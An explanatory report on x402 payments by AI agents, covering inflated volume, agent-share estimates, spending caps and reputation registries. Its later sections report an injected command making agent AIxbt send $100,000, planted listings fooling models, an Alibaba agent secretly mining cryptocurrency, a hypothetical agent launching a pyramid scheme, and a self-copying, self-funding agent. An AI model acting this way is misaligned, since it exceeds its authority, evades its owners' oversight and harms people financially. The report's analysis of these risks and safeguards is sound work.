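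The largest internal cluster belongs to an operator that advertises as lnpay. One source put in 10,000 USDC and supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main address and none to outside sellers. The address received $415,765 because the same money circulated repeatedly, and it sent 98.34% of that total back to the original source. Ling and colleagues classed the payments as internal rather than fictitious because the last few thousand dollars left the cluster.

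One estimate puts independent demand between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes all payments not shown to be fictitious, and it falls to $12.8 million if internal payments are excluded. The lower figure covers only unattributed payments that reached a service listed in Coinbase's Bazaar.

The upper figure is probably far too high. Ling and colleagues trained models on human judgements of which payers looked artificial, and the models flagged 87.82% of payers in the unattributed category. The researchers treat this result cautiously because the people judging may have mistaken ordinary agents for fakes. The lower figure could be too low, because it omits honest sellers who never listed themselves in the Bazaar, or too high, because it may include sellers whose links to their buyers the researchers failed to find.

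Some clusters may also have an innocent explanation. A company that manages wallets for many customers' agents may fund them all from one treasury. If it also handles the sellers' money, its customers' purchases could look like transfers within a single group. Ling and colleagues accept that an internal cluster may be the ledger of such a custodian, and EconoTimes notes that their categories do not establish intent or rule out real business off the blockchain. But Ling and colleagues argue that a facilitator has no reason to send a seller's takings back to whoever funded the buyers, as happened with lnpay. The 63.78% is best read as payments that cannot count as evidence of adoption, though some may have come from real customers.

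More encouragingly, Chainalysis found that in late 2025 the median new wallet held its first deposit for 73 days before paying for anything, but by the third quarter of 2026 it held it for only 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets that qualified for the comparison received another deposit within a month, up from about 71% the year before. Grigera Naón takes the repeat deposits as a sign that developers are funding continuing work. But an operator that automatically tops up its own fleet of wallets would produce the same two trends. In one cluster that Ling and colleagues describe, the main address got money back 16 seconds after funding a payer.

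### Telling an agent from a script

Even a payment between two independent parties doesn't necessarily involve AI. A short program that buys a weather report every hour follows the same payment steps as an AI agent that decides it needs one, and leaves the same record on the blockchain.

Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share in two stages. He began with the $52.7 million in the table of counts and removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This left $25.62 million of likely commerce. He then applied two tests to the payers:

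- **The permissive test** counted a payer as a possible agent if a facilitator had submitted its payments, the average payment was under a dollar, and the amounts varied.
- **The strict test** also required the payer to keep this up for months. In addition, the payer had to appear in ERC-8004, a public register of AI agents, or have paid more than one seller.

The agents' share was 7.5%, or about $1.9 million, by the permissive test and 0.6%, or about $0.15 million, by the strict test. Hodge also estimates that agents moved $5,000 to $11,000 a month during 2026. At that rate the total since launch would be at most about $180,000, so the monthly estimate seems to be based on the strict test.

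The results depend heavily on the requirement that amounts vary, but an agent built for one job might call the same service all day at the same price. Both tests would treat it as a script, and Hodge acknowledges that the method may understate the number of agents. Registration in ERC-8004 is voluntary, so the strict test can also miss agents that buy from only one seller. A simple script that calls a service with changing prices, however, could pass the permissive test. The estimated share therefore depends on how an agent is defined, and the true share could lie outside the range.

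Bitquery's figure is very different. It attributed 71% of payments in August 2026 to agents, but added that those payments were worth almost nothing. Its figure is a share of the number of payments, while Hodge's percentages are shares of money. Bitquery's main example is a wallet on Base that bought from the same seller about three times a second for 52 days, paying about 0.7 cents each time. If the price never changed, the wallet would count as a script under Hodge's tests. Bitquery calls it an agent because nobody approves the purchases, but nobody approves a script's purchases either.

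That wallet alone made about 250,000 purchases a day. Jin and colleagues found an average of 388,051 payments a day across all of Base in a partly overlapping period, so a single busy program can evidently account for a large part of the count.

### What buyers pay for, and what sellers earn

AI model output is the largest category of spending in Chainalysis's data, followed by data and search services, according to FintecDaily. An agent might pay for a more capable model's answer to a hard question, or for a tool that checks code for security flaws. American wallets made 88.1% of the payments for model output.

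Hodge grouped identifiable sellers on Base by month and found that the mix changed over time. Speculation dominated late 2025, when one AI analysis service also received a burst of payments. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went through a single payment contract. Payments to AI services picked up again in the middle of the year, but they went through one intermediary that routes money for agents.

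More than 87% of the payments in Chainalysis's count were for less than 10 cents. Payments above $1 made up about 95% of the value by early 2026, up from about 49% the year before, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. Chainalysis took the shift as a sign that use was spreading beyond small experiments. A few large flows between connected wallets could also have caused the shift, since the payments that Ling and colleagues classed as fictitious carried more than half of all the value on Base.

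For sellers, the Bazaar looks much larger than it is. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues found 25,163 resources in it that accepted payment on Base, but these led to only 811 receiving addresses. Two operations that generate listings from templates had produced 77.48% of the catalogue and had earned about $2,234 from it in total. Of the 811 addresses:

- 624 had received at least one payment, with median lifetime earnings of $3.96
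- 249 had earned at least $10
- 97 had earned at least $100

Many of the listings were also out of date. When the researchers sent an unpaid request to each of the 910 hosts behind the listings, only 474 replied with a working demand for payment. The `upto` scheme appeared in 259 listings, but 185 of those came from one address that had never received a payment.

Jin and colleagues are more optimistic and describe a broad base of sellers. They counted 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers over 30 days, treating every address that received an x402 payment as a seller. However, version 2 lets a seller name a different payee for each request, so one business could account for many of these addresses.

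### A few operators and one currency

x402 activity is concentrated among a small number of payers and facilitators. On Base, the busiest 112 paying wallets made just over half of all payments in Ling and colleagues' data. When the researchers grouped the wallets by operator, three operators accounted for more than half. The largest facilitator handled 63.54% of payments on Base, and a different one handled 67.72% on Solana.

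USDC made up 99.6% of the x402 payment value that Hodge measured on three blockchains, so a problem with that token would affect nearly every seller.

The Solana blockchain overtook Base in daily x402 transactions in August 2026, for the first time since January, according to Solana Compass' *Solana flips Base in daily x402 transactions for the first time* (2026). This doesn't necessarily mean that Solana has more customers, since one address received 64.52% of all x402 payments on Solana in the data up to June.

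Facilitators have also absorbed the cost of running the system. Ling and colleagues put the gas for all the payments they counted on Base at about $355,583, which works out at

$355,583 ÷ 136,708,672 ≈ $0.0026 per payment.

Gas costs about $0.0026 per payment, which is about 26 times the upper limit of $0.0001 in Coinbase's whitepaper but far below the 30 cents that a card payment would cost. On a one-cent call, gas is about a quarter of the price. Bitquery found only one facilitator that charged a fee in August 2026. It took 1% on Base and earned $59,295 that month. A 1% fee on a one-cent call brings in a hundredth of a cent, so a facilitator that had to cover its gas from fees would need a minimum charge, which would make the smallest payments noticeably more expensive.

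## Should AI agents hold and spend money on their own?

Whoever controls a wallet's key can spend its balance through x402, and the protocol does not require a person to approve the payment. Coinbase designed it that way so that agents could work without waiting for human approval. Companies such as AWS accept the idea but put limits on the wallet. Critics argue that money gives an agent new ways to cause harm and makes the agent harder to stop. They disagree with Coinbase about how much freedom a wallet should give an agent, though none of those discussed here wants a person to approve every one-cent payment.

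### The case for paying without approval

In Coinbase's whitepaper, Reppel and colleagues want agents to pay without waiting for a person to open accounts for them. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that American rules require financial institutions to identify their customers. An agent can instead use a blockchain wallet, which needs only a key that any program can generate.

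An agent that can't open a bank account can still spend from its owner's. Marino and Juels list several products that let agents buy things through ordinary bank accounts and card networks. For an agent with an owner, the better argument for x402 is therefore that it lowers the cost of small payments.

Approving a payment also takes a person's time, which can be worth more than the payment itself. If that time is worth $36 an hour, or one cent a second, a five-second approval costs five times as much as a one-cent call. The busiest wallet in Bitquery's data made about three purchases a second, too many for anyone to approve by hand.

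The whitepaper describes a confirmation screen that shows human customers the website, price, token and item. This protects them only partly, because the signature does not cover the item.

An agent's owner can approve a budget once and let the agent spend within it. There is a strong case against approving each payment, but it doesn't justify giving the agent free use of a wallet.

### Limits in place of approval

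*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that safeguards have to be in place before agents act, because software can make thousands of decisions in an instant and people will often be unable to oversee it in real time.

In AWS's payment service for agents, the developer opens a payment session with an expiry time and, optionally, a budget. Once the time or the money runs out, the service refuses further payments, according to AWS's *Create a payment session*. The infrastructure around the agent enforces these limits, as AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) explains, so a web page that fools the model can't make it exceed the budget. If the developer sets no budget, only the expiry time stops further payments.

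*Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, an AWS article republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, says the agent should have permission to spend from the user's wallet and nothing more. It also calls for an automatic record of each payment, including the merchant, the limits in force and the person the agent was acting for. The agent's own log would not be enough, since a faulty agent may record its payments incorrectly.

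A budget shows how much an owner was willing to risk but not what the owner agreed to buy, so several projects add signed proof of consent. Google's AP2 does this with consent records called mandates. IETF's *Delegation* (2026), a draft standard, describes cryptographic proofs that someone has delegated authority to an agent, starting with authority over a budget. x402 could use these proofs to decide whether to accept a payment, but the draft leaves settlement to the payment system.

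Spending limits also have to cover the right payment. *Who told the agent it could spend?* (Canton, 2026) describes an agent that calls a paid tool to settle a supplier's invoice. The agent's wallet checks the amount, the recipient and the owner's spending rules before it pays the tool's x402 fee. The tool then settles the invoice using payment authority the agent already has. A ten-cent limit on x402 payments would therefore cap the fee but not the invoice, which might be for thousands of dollars and would need a separate control.

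### How much a spending cap protects

Suppose an owner lets an agent spend up to $0.10 a call and $5 a day. If a dishonest seller deceives the agent, the owner loses at most $5 that day. If the same trick works on 1,000 agents with the same limits, they can lose

1,000 × $5 = $5,000 a day.

Many agents run on the same few models, so a trick that works on one agent may well work on others. Planted listings worked on all three models that Li and colleagues tested.

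Staying under the cap also does not mean that the owner wanted any of the purchases. An agent could buy useless data 50 times at ten cents a call without breaking either limit. A list of approved sellers would help, but much of x402's appeal is that an agent can buy from sellers its owner has never heard of, and the list would prevent that. It would also be hard to maintain for marketplaces, where the payee can change with each request.

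Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, tested spending caps in a system modelled on HTTP 402. It used simulated payments in the style of UPI, India's instant bank-payment system, instead of a blockchain. A script sent 360 requests, by the researchers' count, divided equally between free access, payment without caps, and payment with caps of $10 a request and $100 a day. Spending in the two paid setups was as follows:

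| Test | Without caps | With caps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | $200 | $100 |
| Deliberate overspending | $150 | $100 |
| Reuse of an old payment token | $100 | $100 |
| Forged payment token | $0 | $0 |
| Token used before it expired | $50 | $50 |
| Same payment submitted twice | $50 | $50 |
| **Total** | **$550** | **$400** |

Of the $150 that the caps saved, $100 came from ordinary requests, half of which the system refused because the daily budget had run out. Uddin and colleagues present the 27.3% fall in spending as evidence that the caps work, but the caps enforced the budget as intended without distinguishing good purchases from bad ones.

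The system also blocked all 20 reused tokens and all 20 forged ones, with or without the caps. These attacks came from dishonest payers. The researchers assumed that the seller's server, which enforced the caps, was honest, so the experiment did not test how well a cap protects an agent from a dishonest seller.

### When the software around the wallet is faulty

A spending cap is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. Jin and colleagues collected problem reports from public software projects that combine AI agents with blockchains, and used AI models to sort them. Of the 377 reports that fit their categories, 118 (31.3%) concerned missing security controls and 33 (8.8%) credential or signing failures.

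In one project, the code that signed transactions was not isolated from the rest of the application, so an attacker who broke into the application might also have been able to sign transactions. The developers moved signing to a separate service that checks each request against a policy. Another agent accepted some invalid Solana addresses and could use a phone's camera and location without asking. Its developers tightened the address check and added a confirmation step for the camera and location.

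Such repairs are far from universal. Jin and colleagues found a substantive response to 205 of the 376 reports they could follow up (54.5%), and to only one of the nine about payment settlement. Few of the reported weaknesses are known to have been exploited, and many of the projects do not use x402. Still, the reports show that developers often give agents access to tools and wallets before adding basic permission checks.

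### Money as a new means of harm

Marino and Juels argue that giving an agent cryptocurrency is more dangerous than giving it ordinary money. Banks can freeze accounts and often reverse mistaken transfers, but most blockchains have no one with that power. Blockchain addresses don't carry names, so investigators may struggle to tell which agent made a payment, or even that an agent made it. Agents can also use smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that pay out automatically, to do business with strangers who have no reason to trust them.

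In the paper's main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can delete the contract, so it may keep attracting victims after the agent has shut down. The agent could also use the proceeds to offer a reward, paid automatically, for committing a crime.

The paper also describes three real incidents:

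- An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to send someone $100 worth of Solana's currency and instead sent tokens worth $450,000.
- An attacker slipped a command to the agent AIxbt that made it send $100,000 worth of ether.
- Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to.

Marino and Juels do not connect either loss to x402. A spending cap would have stopped the first payment and limited the second. The Alibaba case is harder to prevent because it suggests an agent may try to get money even if nobody gives it a wallet.

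The pyramid scheme requires a wallet that can publish smart contracts and send money anywhere. An agent has those powers if it holds the wallet's key, but not if it is limited to x402 payments within a capped session. Developers can easily grant them with Coinbase's AgentKit, a toolkit that lets agents manage wallets and publish contracts. The danger depends more on whether developers grant those powers than on x402 itself.

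Issuers of stablecoins such as USDC can freeze funds, which weakens the claim that nobody can stop an agent's payments. Marino and Juels acknowledge this but reply that money launderers use stablecoins despite these controls. They also accept that some readers will see only familiar blockchain crimes committed by agents instead of people. They answer that agents can operate at a much larger scale, make unexpected mistakes and pursue goals their developers did not intend.

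They propose several safeguards similar to those of companies that sell agent payments, including spending limits and wallets that need a second signature from a person. They also propose having a person approve unusual payments, but want researchers to study how an agent might trick that person into approving without a proper check.

Tomašev and colleagues worry more about many agents acting together. They compare agent markets to high-speed share trading, where automated trading is thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010. If agents trade in the same money as everyone else, a crisis among them could spread to the wider economy. One remedy they consider is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. x402 instead pays sellers in dollar tokens, though its total payments are currently far too small for a failure to spread in this way.

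### Agents that pay for themselves

In February 2026, a developer known as Sigil described Automaton, an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself. The agent regularly checks its wallet balance, cuts spending when money runs low and stops running when the balance reaches zero. It can buy computing power from a related service, Conway Cloud, which takes stablecoins and requires no account or proof of identity. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* notes that the project combines x402 with existing wallets and agent software, and that nobody has yet verified whether it works at a meaningful scale.

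Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied that "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI was bad for the world. He argued that for now this leads agents to produce worthless material instead of solving people's problems. He warned that doing so with more powerful AI would raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome", according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*.

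Someone who pays an agent's bills has a reason to notice when it stops being useful and can cut off its money. A self-funding agent isn't subject to that check. It still has to find customers, which gives it some reason to be useful, but it could also support itself through fraud or spam.

Bankless also reports that the developer Nader Dabit replied by defending the project as an experiment, arguing that crypto has often advanced when people built strange things before anyone saw their value. That is a good argument for running such agents under controlled conditions, but a weaker one for releasing agents that can copy themselves and that no owner can stop by cutting off their money.

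### Who answers for a bad payment?

The whitepaper presents irreversible settlement as an advantage for sellers because, by its figures, customers can dispute card payments for up to 120 days. But if an agent buys the wrong thing, the payer can only ask for a refund.

This hardly matters for a single one-cent call, since a dispute would cost more than the call. It matters more when one seller deceives many agents. In the example of the $5 cap, the seller gains $5,000 in a day, but no owner loses more than $5, and few would spend an afternoon trying to recover it.

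Writing for TRM Labs, Hodge gives three reasons why it is hard to establish who is responsible for an agent's payment:

- **Nobody verifies ownership.** People can declare in a public registry that they own an agent's address, but registration is voluntary and most don't do it.
- **No person approves the payment.** The agent signs and the facilitator submits the transfer, so there is no point at which a bank-style hold or review would normally take place.
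- **The payments are small but numerous.** They fall below almost every limit on value and exceed almost every limit on number, so checks designed for human spending do not work well.

The second point describes the usual arrangement, which a developer can change by turning on a confirmation step like the one in Cloudflare's software. The third is harder to fix. An alert for payments above $1,000 would miss every call in the $5 example, while an alert for 50 payments a day would also go off for many legitimate agents. Hodge recommends monitoring designed for large numbers of payments.

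The legal controls that Marino and Juels describe mostly apply to companies that hold or exchange money. Banks must identify their customers, and cryptocurrency rules often place similar duties on exchanges and on companies that keep customers' keys. An agent with its own key can pay a seller without using any of these companies, although a facilitator may still screen the payment. Identifying the wallet's owner also would not settle whether the loss should fall on the owner who set the budget, the developer whose software failed, or the seller whose description misled the agent.

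### Can a public registry show which agents to trust?

The ERC-8004 register is meant to help an agent judge a stranger before paying. It gives each agent an identity and lets others leave ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied its records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May.

The three networks had 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

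The ratings were even less useful. On each network, at least 98.7% came with no proof of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent USDC through the kind of signed transfer that x402 uses, so most could not have used one to pay the agents they rated.

Ratings are also easy to manipulate. The register calculates a simple average and accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating can move the average to any target *τ* if its value is

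*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. To bring that average down to zero, an attacker would need a single rating of

*v* = 0 − 1,552 × 99.9 ≈ −155,000.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but one extra rating of 100 would still be enough to raise the median agent's average to 90. Submitting a rating on Base costs about $0.0027.

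Xiong and colleagues also looked for reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from the same source. This test flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base as probably coordinated. Removing their ratings would leave 86.8% of rated agents there with none. The true share of coordinated reviewers may be lower, because customers of the same exchange could also appear connected. The lack of payment evidence doesn't depend on this test.

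Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring proof of a real interaction, such as a settled x402 payment. Requiring a payment would stop the easiest fakes, but an operator could still produce the proof by paying itself. They also suggest that reviewers put up a deposit that they lose if a rating proves false. This would make fake ratings more expensive, but someone would have to decide which ratings are false.
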